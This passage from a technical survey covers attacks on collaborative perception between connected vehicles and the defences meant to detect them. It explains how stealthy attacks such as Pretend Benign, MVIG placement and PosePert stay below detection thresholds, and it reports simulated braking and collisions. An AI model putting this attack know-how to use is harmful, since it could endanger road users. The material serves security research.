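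$$L_{\text{motion}} = \sum_{\text{paths}} (\text{rebuilding error}) + \kappa\cdot(\text{number of boxes without a full path}),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed penalty.

The penalty for missing paths can also penalize honest senders. A pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a truck has no earlier path, so an honest report of the pedestrian raises the sender's score just as a false one would. GCP also uses only the first test until it has stored five frames, or about a second of V2X-Sim data, so an agent that attacks on arrival avoids the motion test.

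When GCP has discarded some of a sender's earlier messages, it fills the gap by predicting each object's position from its previous motion. In the experiments this worked best for up to three frames in a row. After a longer gap, GCP clears the history and starts again.

GCP adds the two scores using learned weights, converts the sum into a conformal p-value and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule across the senders. The rule limits the expected share of flags that fall on honest senders. Tao and colleagues set this limit to 0.36, compared with MADE's 0.05, because it caught every attack in a sample of 389 messages, all from one scene. They describe the choice as conservative, but when no sender is malicious, every flag is wrong, so the setting allows false flags in up to 36 percent of frames.

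The measured drop in accuracy is smaller than this limit suggests. Without an attacker, GCP lowers AP@0.5 from 80.52 to 78.42, a loss of about an eighth of the gain from collaboration.

### What the motion test adds

Against ordinary attacks, GCP leads MADE by less than one point, so the case for using it depends on its results against BAC. Removing the motion test lowered GCP's AP@0.5 only from 77.54 to 77.21 under PGD, but from 76.64 to 69.23 under BAC. With three malicious agents and half of all messages false, GCP scored 70.22, while MADE fell to 51.94 and the best of the other defences scored 64.48, about the same as the ego agent alone. When two BAC attackers colluded, GCP lost another 2.4 points.

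GCP takes 26 milliseconds per frame, including 21 for the autoencoder. It needs no extra messages and is fast enough for a system running at 20 frames per second.

These results mostly concern attacks that try to cause as many errors as possible. Tao and colleagues also tested false cars made from simulated laser returns, and GCP stopped 84.5 percent of these attacks. They attribute this to the false cars being sparse and appearing only intermittently in the detections. In the comparison with CAD in the previous section, GCP was among the detectors that caught only 12 to 21 percent of targeted attacks. The motion test cannot detect a false car that stays in view and moves like a real one, and Tao and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

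### When the ego agent's own data may be false

GCP still relies on the ego agent's sensors being accurate. An attacker could falsify their data without accessing the car's computer, for example by firing laser pulses at its LiDAR. The detector might then exclude honest agents, as it might if a sensor were dirty or damaged.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* uses pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), which compares new detections with those the ego agent accepted in the previous frame. PRBI treats the ego agent's current feature map as one more message that may be false. The ego agent's software must still be uncompromised, because it runs the tests.

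PRBI measures the similarity of two frames as the number of matching boxes divided by the number of different objects in both frames together:

$$J = \frac{M}{|D_t|+|D_{t-1}|-M}.$$

Here $D_t$ and $D_{t-1}$ are the two sets of boxes and $M$ is the number of matches. If each frame has ten boxes and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. If only three match, it is 3/17, or 0.18. The supplement to *All Vehicles Can Lie* reports similarities of around 0.8 with honest agents in urban, suburban and junction scenes from V2X-Sim, and mostly below 0.3 under PGD, BIM and C&W attacks. PRBI flags a possible attack when the similarity falls below 0.35.

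It then splits all the agents into two groups, fuses each group's maps separately and compares both results with the previous frame. If a group's similarity is above 0.35, every member of that group gets a clean result. This takes two extra tests per frame, regardless of the number of agents.

The share of clean tests indicates how many attackers there are. If PRBI splits the agents at random, each attacker has an even chance of landing in either group. A given group is therefore free of attackers with probability $(1/2)^k$, where $k$ is the number of attackers. If $\eta$ is the share of tests that come out clean, then

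$$k \approx \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

A share of 0.5 implies one attacker, 0.25 implies two and 0.125 implies three. In a trial with two attackers among five vehicles, the share was 0.258 after 29 frames, which gives an estimate of 1.95 attackers.

In operation, PRBI splits the agents by suspicion rather than at random. It rounds down its current estimate of the number of attackers, puts that many of the most suspicious agents in one group and puts the rest in the other. If there are two attackers and the estimate is below 2, at least one attacker remains in the second group, so no clean results come in and the estimate rises. If the estimate is 2 or more, both attackers are in the first group, so the second group passes and the estimate falls. The estimate therefore settles around the true number, provided that PRBI has ranked the attackers as the most suspicious agents.

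This feedback is necessary because PRBI counts clean results per vehicle instead of per group. Attackers never get a clean result, so with purely random splits the share for two attackers among five vehicles would be 0.15 and the formula would give 2.7.

The ranking uses Bayes' rule to combine each agent's recent and long-term results, but it mostly depends on whether an agent has ever been in a clean group. It gives an agent with no clean results zero probability of being honest. If both groups fail in the first suspicious frame, PRBI keeps splitting them until it finds a clean group. It stops testing once its estimate of the number of malicious agents is stable and matches the number of agents without a clean result.

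### Fewer tests in each frame, spread over more frames

With five vehicles, PRBI averaged 2.5 tests per frame across scenes with one to four malicious vehicles, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for PASAC. In the worst case, when the first suspicious frame required a full search, PRBI made eight tests.

The per-frame comparison favors PRBI because PRBI needs several frames to identify the attackers. It took an average of 2.25 frames with one attacker and 4.27 with four. Multiplying by the tests per frame gives totals of about 4.5 and 12 tests. PASAC used 4.8 tests with one attacker and 8 with four, and finished within a single frame. PRBI's advantage is that it spreads its tests over several frames, which helps when every frame has a deadline.

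The next table gives AP@0.5 for V2VNet with two of the five vehicles malicious.

| | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.02 | 13.51 | 10.68 |
| PRBI | 68.93 | 68.76 | 71.87 |
| One vehicle alone | 56.35 | 56.35 | 56.35 |
| No attacker | 80.73 | 80.73 | 80.73 |

Averaged over the three attacks, PRBI scored 69.85, PASAC 68.39 and ROBOSAC 64.13. PRBI led PASAC by almost four points when the model fused the feature maps by adding them, but PASAC was slightly ahead when the model took their maximum.

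According to the results section, PRBI recovered between 79.4 and 86.9 percent of the AP lost to attacks. The abstract describes these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack, but the tables support the results section. For example, PGD lowered AP@0.5 by 63.71 points, and PRBI recovered 51.91 of them, or 81.5 percent. The same calculation for AP@0.7 gives 77.2 percent, and the average of the two is 79.4 percent.

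PRBI identified every malicious vehicle in these experiments, even when four out of five were malicious and any majority vote would fail. It wrongly excluded about 6 percent of honest vehicles when two of the five were malicious, and none with other numbers of attackers. The paper gives no separate results for scenes in which the ego agent's own data were false, although this case distinguishes PRBI from the other detectors.

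### What PRBI has to assume

PRBI needs a correct first frame. If an attack is already under way when the ego agent joins the group, the attacker's false boxes become the reference. A group that includes the attacker might then match the reference better than an honest group, and PRBI would exclude the wrong agents.

The set of attackers also has to stay the same, and all of them have to attack in the same frames. If two malicious agents take turns, the one sending honest data can end up in a group that passes, and a single pass is enough to give it a nonzero probability of being honest. In the supplement's test, PRBI still found all the attackers when they attacked in every frame, every third frame or every fifth frame, but the set of attackers was fixed. Once PRBI has settled on a set of attackers, the published algorithm runs no further tests, so an agent that turns malicious later goes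 unnoticed.

PRBI also reacts only to attacks that change the detections abruptly. Suppose the ego agent detects ten cars that would otherwise match perfectly between two frames. An attacker could hide six of them and leave a similarity of 0.4, or add 18 false cars and leave 0.36. In either case, PRBI would not run its tests. According to the supplement, missing such an attack is tolerable because high similarity means that perception has not suffered much. That may hold for average precision, but a hidden car could be the one approaching the ego agent at a junction.

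The estimate takes much longer to settle in larger groups, needing about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At V2X-Sim's five frames per second, that is about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds, probably longer than many cars spend at the same junction. In the meantime, the ego agent fuses data only from agents that have had at least one clean result. This offers some protection but also excludes honest agents that have yet to pass a test.

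### Trust based on what an agent should have seen

A detector can keep a running score for each agent instead of searching for a fixed set of attackers. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) does this for a city junction where cars and roadside units send their object detections to a central computer. As with PRBI, no agent has to be trustworthy, but the central computer does.

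A missing report counts against an agent only if the agent should have seen the object. So each agent traces its LiDAR beams to find which parts of the ground it can see, and sends an outline of that area along with the objects it detects. If an agent fails to report a pedestrian in its visible area, the central computer slightly lowers both its trust in the agent and its confidence that the pedestrian exists. If a truck blocks the agent's view of the pedestrian, the missing report changes neither.

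MATE, the multi-agent trust estimator, stores two numbers for every agent and every tracked object. The first, $\alpha$, counts evidence in favour and the second, $\beta$, counts evidence against, and the trust score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When an agent reports an object with a trust score of 0.9, it gains 0.9 in favour and 0.1 against. When it fails to report the same object even though the object is in plain view, it gains 0.1 in favour and 0.9 against. The full method also weights each piece of evidence by its certainty, and can count negative evidence several times so that agents lose trust faster than they gain it.

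Old evidence fades. In one version, a fraction $\omega$ of the difference between the current value and the starting value $\alpha_0$ disappears in each frame before the new evidence $\Delta$ comes in:

$$\alpha_t = (1-\omega)\,\alpha_{t-1}+\omega\,\alpha_0+\Delta.$$

If an agent supplies the same amount of evidence in every frame, $\alpha$ levels off at $\alpha_0+\Delta/\omega$. With $\omega = 0.1$, an hour of honest reports adds no more to $\alpha$ than ten frames of fresh evidence, so an attacker can't build up unlimited credit in advance. But an agent caught lying recovers its trust at the same rate once it behaves well or stays silent.

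The central computer gives distrusted agents less influence on the estimated positions of objects, and it flags objects with low trust scores without deleting them.

Hallyburton and Pajic ran three case studies in the CARLA driving simulator, each with four agents at a junction. They measure tracking error with a score that combines position errors with penalties for missing and extra objects. When one agent reported stationary false objects, MATE removed 94 percent of the error the attack added. When two of the four agents reported moving false objects, it removed 76 percent on average. In the third case, one agent hid two real objects. The other agents could still see them, so the combined result hardly changed, but MATE quickly lowered the malicious agent's trust score.

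According to the paper's introduction, MATE detects compromised agents with nearly 90 percent accuracy. But the corresponding scores in the first case study, 87 percent for agents and 92 percent for objects, measure how close the trust values were to the ideal values of 0 and 1. They don't measure how many attackers MATE would flag or how many honest agents it would flag by mistake.

Hallyburton and Pajic name three weaknesses of MATE. Several attackers can support each other's false objects, MATE has little data to compare when few agents watch the same area, and an agent can lie about what it can see. For example, an agent could claim that a truck is blocking its view and leave out a pedestrian without penalty. The experiments don't cover this last weakness.

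### One false report among many true ones

An attacker that wants to cause a crash could report honestly until a suitable moment and then lie about one car. Its past honesty protects it only briefly, because older evidence counts for less, but the honest reports it sends alongside the lie protect it more.

Suppose an agent reports ten objects in every frame, each with a trust score of 0.9, so its own trust is close to 0.9. It then starts hiding one of them. In each frame, the nine honest reports and the omission add 8.2 points in favour of trusting it and 1.8 against. Without extra weight for negative evidence, the agent's trust falls to 0.82 and stays there however long the attack lasts. If the omission's negative evidence counts five times, trust falls to 0.60.

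If the agent reports all ten real objects and adds a false one, the omission penalty doesn't apply. The false object has no history, so its trust score may be around 0.5, and the agent's trust falls only to 0.86. The agent's own reports also count as evidence that the false object exists.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* tested MATE on OPV2V with late fusion. The attackers behaved honestly for ten frames and then lied about one object for ten more. MATE flagged 97.2 percent of agents that hid an object, compared with 14.5 percent of honest agents in the same test. When attackers added an object instead, it flagged 11.4 percent of them and 10.1 percent of honest agents. Quadrupling the weight of negative evidence raised detection of agents that added an object to 35.6 percent, but false positives rose to 32.0 percent. MATE had also flagged more than a fifth of agents during the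 ten honest frames. Changing the flagging threshold would not have helped, because MATE's ability to separate agents that added one object from honest agents was close to chance over all thresholds.

SABER, the rival detector that the same paper proposes, keeps a separate record for each agent's reports about each object. It first looks for repeated contradictions using a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+\ell_t).$$

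The term $\ell_t$ is positive when the agent leaves out an established object in its visible area or reports one that matches nothing the group has established. Otherwise it is negative. Its size depends on how often honest agents make such errors. If that rate is 10 percent and SABER tests for a rate of 50 percent, each contradiction adds 1.61 and each agreement subtracts 0.59. Later agreements soon cancel out an occasional mistake, but persistent lying pushes the total over a threshold.

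SABER then compares the agent's reports about that object with the other agents' reports. It limits the agent's overall trust to its lowest score for any object under examination, so even a hundred correct reports about other cars can't raise that limit. The comparison has to exclude the agent's own reports. When the researchers included them and kept the same threshold, detection of agents that added an object fell from 100 percent to 0.

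In the ten-frame test, SABER flagged every agent that added an object and 90.3 percent of those that hid one, with false positive rates of 5.6 and 3.5 percent. It also works with intermediate fusion if the receiver decodes each sender's feature map separately. Against the targeted attacks by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, it caught 87.6 percent of spoofing attempts and 85.9 percent of removal attempts, with false positive rates below 1.5 percent.

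Short attacks are much harder to catch. The next table gives SABER's detection rates for one falsified object in late fusion.

| Length of attack | Object added | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 1.2% | 75.3% |
| 7 frames | 26.6% | 88.7% |
| 10 frames | 100% | 90.3% |
| 20 frames | 98.4% | 93.2% |

At ten frames per second, an attacker can add a false car for half a second with almost no risk of detection. Switching to a different false object every half second would also help the attacker, because SABER starts a new record for each object.

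The effect of such a short attack depends on the driving software. The SABER paper cites a tracker that runs at 30 frames per second and drops a known object only after 60 missed detections, so hiding a car for half a second would have little effect on that tracker. This does not protect a car that has only just come into view, because the tracker has no earlier record of it.

The tests also provide little evidence about attackers with long honest records. SABER and MATE both started with empty histories in every 30-frame scene, so the attackers had only one second to earn trust. The fading formula suggests that a longer record would not help them much under MATE. It would matter more with PRBI or with ROBOSAC's shortcut for stable groups, since both eventually stop testing.

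## Attacks designed to stay below detection thresholds

Most of the detectors described so far measure how far a message disagrees with other evidence and raise an alarm when the disagreement passes a threshold. An attacker that knows this can place errors where there is no other evidence to compare them with, or make each error small enough to look like ordinary noise. Blind area confusion also favoured places that the ego agent sees badly, but it was designed to cause as many errors as possible. The attacks in this section do less damage in order to avoid detection.

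### Agreeing wherever the ego agent can check

An honest message confirms what the ego agent sees clearly, settles doubtful detections and adds objects from its blind spots. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, designed an attack, PB, that imitates this pattern while making the result worse. The attacker decodes the ego agent's feature map, its own map and the fused map, then compares the three to decide what to do in each place. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, give the rules in full:

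| What the maps show | What PB does there |
|---|---|
| The ego agent detects an object with high confidence | keeps it detected, but less accurately |
| The ego agent is unsure, and the fused map supports the object | hides the object |
| The ego agent is unsure, and the fused map does not support the object | makes the model confident that it exists |
| The attacker and the fused map show an object that the ego agent misses | hides the object |
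| No map shows anything | adds a false object, preferably near the attacker and far from the ego agent |

PB treats clear detections differently because a consensus test depends on them. It weakens them too, but a penalty applies as soon as a detection's confidence or its overlap with the original box falls below a chosen minimum. If the minimum confidence is 0.6, the penalty is 0.11 at a confidence of 0.59, 0.69 at 0.35, and zero above 0.6. The boxes that ROBOSAC compares therefore stay roughly where they were.

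The supplement to *Pretend Benign* tests the attack on V2V4Real, a real-road dataset. Without a defence, PGD reduced AP@0.5 from 0.55 to 0.09 and PB reduced it to 0.15. ROBOSAC stopped every PGD attack and brought the score back to 0.49. This is presumably what the ego agent achieves alone, since the score was the same for all three older attacks in the test. PB got past ROBOSAC in 98 percent of cases and AP@0.5 stayed at 0.15, so a car relying on ROBOSAC would have done much better by ignoring its neighbours. PB also got past FLD, a defence by the same team, in 83 percent of cases.

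He and colleagues counted the false boxes that each attack left, using the OPV2V dataset and Where2comm, a model in which agents send only the parts of the feature map that seem most useful for detection. This selection helps PB because the ego agent requests data about the places where it is unsure.

| One attacker | AP@0.5 | False boxes per frame |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| PGD | 0.04 | 29.8 |
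| BIM | about 0 | 321.2 |
| PB | 0.37 | 2.7 |

PB does less damage than PGD or BIM, but it adds only about two false boxes per frame, so a detector that counts implausible boxes would have difficulty catching it. The same detector would catch PGD and BIM immediately.

### PB without the victim's model

In its original form, PB requires access to the victim's network. The supplement shows that the attack is less effective on other networks, to varying degrees. Depending on the pair of models, AP@0.7 fell from 0.81 to 0.76 or 0.77, from 0.83 to 0.69 or 0.72, and from 0.89 to 0.61 or 0.50.

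Lin, Huang and colleagues prepare the attack on several substitute models and keep what works across them. On the road, a small network predicts the regions to target and the attacker reuses stored patterns, which takes 40 to 56 milliseconds per message. The attacker needs a compatible feature format but no access to the victim's model or its detections. The defenses ROBOSAC and FLD accepted the malicious sender in nearly 100 percent of cases.

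That acceptance rate measures stealth but not harm, because a defence should also accept a harmless message. In the supplement's tests, one of the transferred attacks apparently passed FLD but lowered AP@0.7 only from 0.81 to 0.77.

The same paper proposes a defence, STTrust, that detects more than 90 percent of PB-style attacks. STTrust first compares the sender's features and detected areas with the ego agent's. It then corrects for the motion of the ego agent and the objects, and checks whether the areas where the sender reports objects move smoothly between frames. PB chooses its regions frame by frame, so its false objects tend to appear, jump and vanish. STTrust also keeps a trust record for each sender.

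Like the consensus tests, the first check could exclude useful senders, because it requires a minimum overlap between what the sender and the ego agent detect. The motion check relies on the attacker failing to keep false data consistent over time, but the next attack maintains that consistency.

### Finding ground that no honest vehicle sees

PB searches for places the ego agent can't check, but a third vehicle may see them. CAD, the defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, relies on such vehicles. The attack by Tao and colleagues therefore tries to predict which places no vehicle in the group will be able to see.

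It represents the group as a mutual view information graph (MVIG). Each vehicle is a node, described by its position and how much of its surroundings it marks as free, occupied or unknown. Each link is weighted by the mutual information between two vehicles' maps, which measures how much one map reveals about the other. A neural network takes the graphs from the last five frames and scores every patch of ground for two frames ahead.

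During training, the network learns to prefer places where a false object would be convincing and close to the victim, and to avoid existing boxes and places where the vehicles' occupancy maps contradict each other. If CAD is in use, the attacker reads the shared occupancy maps directly. Otherwise, it estimates them from the feature maps. The full calculation takes 115 milliseconds, within the two-frame limit of 200 milliseconds.

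Choosing the false car's location this way cut CAD's detection rate by more than half but barely changed the rates of the other detectors. ROBOSAC detected 14.8 percent of the MVIG attacks and 12.0 percent of ordinary spoofing attacks. The corresponding rates were 17.2 and 18.1 percent for CP-Guard, and 13.0 and 12.2 percent for GCP. These detectors compare whole sets of boxes, so a single false car is hard to detect wherever it is placed.

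A larger search area gives the attacker more blind spots to choose from. CAD caught 40.2 percent of the false cars when the attacker's search was limited to a 15-metre zone and 14.8 percent when the zone was 50 metres. However, a false car farther away is less likely to make the victim brake.

To keep a false car in view for several frames, the attack moves it along a path with limits on changes of speed and direction. The attack stops when the predicted chance of going unnoticed gets too low. Without this stopping rule, CAD caught 85.3 percent of the false cars, about as many as with no optimisation. With a stricter rule, CAD caught fewer attacks, but the attacker also attacked less often.

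Tao and colleagues also give a theory of where a group is vulnerable, and it doesn't fit their results. They score a region $R$ by

$$V(R) = H_{\text{group}}(R) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i(R),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, over the labels free, occupied and unknown. $H_{\text{group}}$ uses the group's combined labels and $H_i$ those of vehicle $i$. They claim that a region is vulnerable exactly when $V$ is above some positive threshold. Suppose one honest vehicle marks a side street as free and another marks it as unknown. Each map is uniform, so both individual entropies are 0, while the combined labels are split evenly and $V$ is 0.69. If both vehicles mark the street as unknown, $V$ is 0. Yet CAD can expose a false car in the first street, which one vehicle sees as empty, and has no evidence at all in the second. The formula measures disagreement and gives the best hiding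 place the lowest score. The drop in CAD's detection rate comes from experiments and doesn't depend on the formula.

### GLST's reply to several PB attackers

GLST, a defence by He and colleagues, is a direct response to PB. Local differences make up 50 percent of a sender's trust score, the distance between whole maps 30 percent and the similarity of the pattern 20 percent. The table gives AP@0.5 under PB.

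| PB attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

LUCIA, the trust-weighting defence by Wang, Muller and colleagues, handles a single PB attacker better than GLST does. PB keeps the ego agent's clear boxes in place but changes the feature map in many regions, which can be detected by measuring the distance between whole maps. The attack is therefore much harder to detect by comparing boxes than by comparing features.

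With two attackers, LUCIA fails because the malicious maps no longer stand out. It gave honest agents an average trust of 0.68 and attackers 0.62, while GLST gave honest agents 0.32 and attackers 0.02. In tests by He and colleagues with two attackers, removing GLST's local-difference measure reduced accuracy at the strict IoU threshold of 0.7 more than removing either of its other measures.

ROBOSAC scores better against two attackers than against one. A likely reason is that one PB message keeps the fused result just inside ROBOSAC's threshold, while two together push it over and trigger a new draw.

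With three and four attackers, GLST scores 0.67, about the same as the 0.68 that Xu and colleagues measured on OPV2V for a car with the same type of detector and no collaboration. The two experiments differ in training and set-up, but GLST probably gains little from the remaining honest senders.

GLST also has a gap in the ego agent's blind spots, where PB is meant to be strongest. The local measures cover only cells where the ego agent's own features are strong, and features are usually weak in a blind spot. If a sender changed only one blind spot, GLST would have to detect the change by comparing whole maps.

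### Why distant errors may not matter much

Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that attacks in blind spots rarely affect driving. In the PB example they examined, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim, several lanes away. This distance is partly due to PB's design, which favours placing false objects far from the victim. The MVIG attack operates closer to the victim, and some blind spots are nearby, such as a crossing hidden behind a delivery truck.

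*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* finds that unintentional perception errors are more common far from the observing vehicle and are mostly brief. A false object in the distance therefore resembles an ordinary mistake, and the driving software has time to correct it. An error close to the victim is more dangerous, but the victim's own sensors usually cover that area.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

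Zhang, Zhang and Mao's PosePert attack targets a real car that the victim can see and shifts its detected position slightly to one side, rather than hiding the car or adding a fake one. Zhang and Mao's earlier attack, from *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), also adapts its strategy to the traffic.

Tests that look for extra or missing boxes don't detect a small shift in a box's position. For a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a sideways shift of half a metre leaves an IoU of 0.6 with the true position, which is high enough for most tests to match the two boxes. The shifted box covers 2 square metres of ground that should be free, which is close to CAD's alarm threshold.

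MADE's match loss barely changes either. In the earlier example with ten cars, shifting one car so that its IoU falls from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the loss only from 0.20 to 0.22, far less than hiding the car would.

Producing such a small shift is harder than spoofing or removing a car. The true and false positions overlap, so an attacker's attempts to erase the car from one and create it at the other conflict in the shared area. Honest vehicles also keep reporting the car's true position. PosePert computes the features of a car at the shifted position and, in its full version, amplifies them until they outweigh those from honest vehicles. A small neural network then corrects the result, using only data the attacker has at that moment. The process takes 36 milliseconds.

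Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested single frames with random shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres and counted an attack as successful if the detected box overlapped the intended one with an IoU above 0.5. The full attack succeeded in 75 to 94 percent of cases for three models on OPV2V and in 76 percent on V2X-Real. The older PGD attack, adapted to the same goal, succeeded in 9 to 19 percent.

This test slightly overstates the success of every attack. When the intended box is half a metre from the true box, the two already have an IoU above 0.5, so the attack counts as a success even if the detected box does not move. On OPV2V, the PGD attack left the average overlap with the target unchanged or slightly lower but still had a success rate of 9 to 15 percent, which is probably close to the rate with no attack.

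PosePert also works in mixed fleets whose models share a feature format. On HEAL, attacks prepared on one type of model succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases against another type, compared with 73.3 percent against the same type. Wang, Liu and colleagues had found a similar weakness with HetPoison.

### Signal dilution

A defence that gives each message a single score averages the attacker's change over the whole map. Suppose a map has $M$ cells, and honest maps differ by about the same amount in each cell. If the attacker multiplies the difference by $r$ in $n$ of the cells, the average difference grows by a factor of

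$$1 + (r-1)\,\frac{n}{M}.$$

The map in these experiments has 140,800 cells (704 by 200), and PosePert changes a region of about 400, less than 0.3 percent. If the attacker triples the average difference within that region, the average over the whole map rises by only 0.6 percent. Maps from honest agents vary much more than that from one scene to the next, so no threshold on the whole-map average can separate the attack from normal variation.

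The measurements match this calculation. Under attack, LUCIA's trust in the malicious sender fell from 0.509 to 0.494, which barely changed the sender's weight in the fusion. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao measured the same kind of distance only in the area around the shifted car, the attack stood out by a factor of 3 to 9.

Dilution also explains why LUCIA stopped a single PB attacker but misses PosePert. PB changes many places at once, so its total distance is large even though each change looks plausible on its own.

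### From small shifts to a predicted lane change

Showing a car half a metre out of place is harmless in a single frame, but over several frames it can mislead driving software, which tracks each object and predicts where it will go. If a neighbouring car seems to drift half a metre sideways over three frames, or 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is 1.7 metres per second. At that speed, it would move 3.3 metres in two seconds, about the width of a lane. The victim's software then predicts that the car will cut in, although the car's reported position was never more than half a metre wrong.

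The attacker watches the traffic, predicts how the scene will develop, plans the next shifts and revises the plan in every frame. It doesn't know which prediction software the victim uses, but an attack prepared on one predictor worked about as well on another, because most of the harm comes from misleading the tracker, whose output every predictor uses.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested this attack on 102 driving scenarios from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real. They called a result dangerous if the predicted path of the shifted car came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19 to 50 percent of the OPV2V scenarios, depending on the model and on what the attacker knew, and in 7 to 11 percent of the V2X-Real scenarios.

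The median error in the predicted path was about 3 metres in the white-box attacks, well below the paper's headline figure of up to 10 metres of average error. The attacker's planned paths had a median error of about 9 metres. Tracking software smooths out part of each shift, and in some scenarios the prediction veered away from the victim.

### Braking tests in simulation

Recorded data can't show how a car would respond, so Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran the attack in the CARLA simulator with a victim that perceives, plans and drives. In 12 runs, the attacker shifted a car from the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked needlessly in 9 of them. On average, it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second.

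In 10 other runs, a stopped car partly blocked the victim's lane, and the attacker shifted the car's perceived position out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 of them. Its time to collision, meaning the time left before impact at the current speed, fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. Some runs ended in collisions, including two at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

These conditions favoured the attacker because it was the only vehicle sharing data with the victim, so there was no honest data to counteract the shift. The victim was travelling at only about 22 km/h in the cases the paper describes. When the team repeated the attack on roads where it had worked, the victim sometimes didn't brake. The runs show that a half-metre error can change what a car does, but 22 runs are too few to show how often this would happen in traffic.

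### Checking only the objects that matter

PoseGuard, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose against their own attack, avoids dilution by testing individual objects. It works in three stages:

1. It selects detected objects that could affect the ego agent's driving, such as a car whose predicted path comes close to the ego agent's own.
2. For each one, it compares the box after fusion with the box that the ego agent detects alone. If the two agree closely, it accepts the object.
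3. For the rest, it cuts out the features around the box from every agent's map and measures how far they differ. A difference larger than in 95 percent of honest cases raises an alarm.

The table shows the percentage of attacks detected in the driving scenarios when every threshold is set to allow 5 percent false positives. Ranges span the results for attackers with different knowledge of the victim's software.

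| | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 11–13 | 5 | 7 | 80–84 |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 6–8 | 8–9 | 7 | 58–59 |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 5–6 | 5 | 7–8 | 76–77 |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 6–7 | 4 | 6 | 49–53 |

Flagging messages at random would catch 5 percent at this setting, so LUCIA and MADE do little better than chance. CAD does better against single-frame shifts of up to 2 metres, but it caught only 4.6 percent of those below half a metre. PoseGuard also raised an alarm in all 22 CARLA runs.

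Zhang, Zhang and Mao implemented the rival defences themselves, some of them incompletely. Their version of MADE uses only the reconstruction loss, although the match loss provided most of MADE's protection in the original experiments. Their version of LUCIA measures each sender's distance only from the ego agent, not from all the other agents. The full versions would probably fail too, since a small shift hardly changes the match loss and dilution affects any distance measured over the whole map, but the exact rates apply only to the simplified versions. The CAD figures are more trustworthy in one respect, because two of the three authors helped design CAD and had no obvious reason to weaken it.

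PoseGuard's own figures may be too high for the complete system, because the main comparison tested only the third stage and assumed that the first two had passed the object on. The second stage accepts objects whose boxes agree closely before and after fusion, and a half-metre shift might be small enough to count as agreement. PosePert would then get through without any inspection. A stricter limit could prevent this, but it would send more honest detections to the third stage.

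The description of the third stage is also inconsistent. In the design, PoseGuard first scales each agent's features to the same overall strength, which would remove much of the amplification. The results section, however, describes a comparison of raw features and credits the amplification for PoseGuard's success.

### What the attacker gives up for stealth

PoseGuard detects the amplification that makes PosePert effective. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also tested a weaker variant without amplification or the correcting network. The next table compares this variant with the full attack on single frames, with results in percent.

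| | Weaker variant: success | caught by CAD | caught by PoseGuard | Full attack: success | caught by CAD | caught by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 42 | 14 | 9 | 75 | 50 | 96 |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 68 | 22 | 15 | 94 | 47 | 99 |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 62 | 19 | 10 | 93 | 73 | 98 |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 58 | 12 | 9 | 76 | 22 | 81 |

Zhang, Zhang and Mao describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, who must choose between a reliable attack and a stealthy one. Judging by the table, the weaker variant seems the better choice against PoseGuard. If detection doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds, the full attack on AttFusion with OPV2V succeeds undetected in 3 percent of cases, and the weaker one in 38 percent. For V2VNet, the figures are about 1 and 58 percent. Some of the weaker variant's successes would have been counted even without an attack, but it remains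 far ahead after subtracting 9 to 15 percentage points to account for them.

On V2X-Real, amplification alone raised the attack's success rate only from 58 to 59 percent, but it raised PoseGuard's detection rate from 9 to 68 percent. Most of the full attack's extra success there came from the correcting network.

CAD caught more of the weaker attacks than PoseGuard did in all four rows, but it still missed at least three quarters of them. CAD checks for bounding boxes on free ground and PoseGuard checks for unusual features, so using both might catch more attacks than either alone. The paper doesn't test the combination.

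PoseGuard therefore limits how strong an attack can be without being detected, which makes each shift less accurate. The weaker variant's average overlap with the intended position was 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for the full attack. Misleading a tracker takes several accurate shifts in a row, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran the driving scenarios only with the full attack, so it is unclear whether the weaker one could make a car brake.

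## False alarms, real-road evidence and what follows a flag

Zhang, Zhang and Mao compared PoseGuard with other detectors, all set to a false positive rate of 5 percent, and MADE has the same target rate. On a road where nearly every sender is honest, a detector with that rate would flag more honest cars than attackers, even though the rate looks low in an experiment where every scene contains an attacker.

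### How often a flag is right

At the largest perturbation on V2X-Sim, Zhao and colleagues measured a true positive rate of about 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5.5 percent for each sender in each frame. A car running this detector at ten frames per second with three honest senders nearby would make 30 tests per second and raise an average of 1.65 false flags per second, or about one every 0.6 seconds.

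Let $\pi$ be the share of senders that are malicious, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

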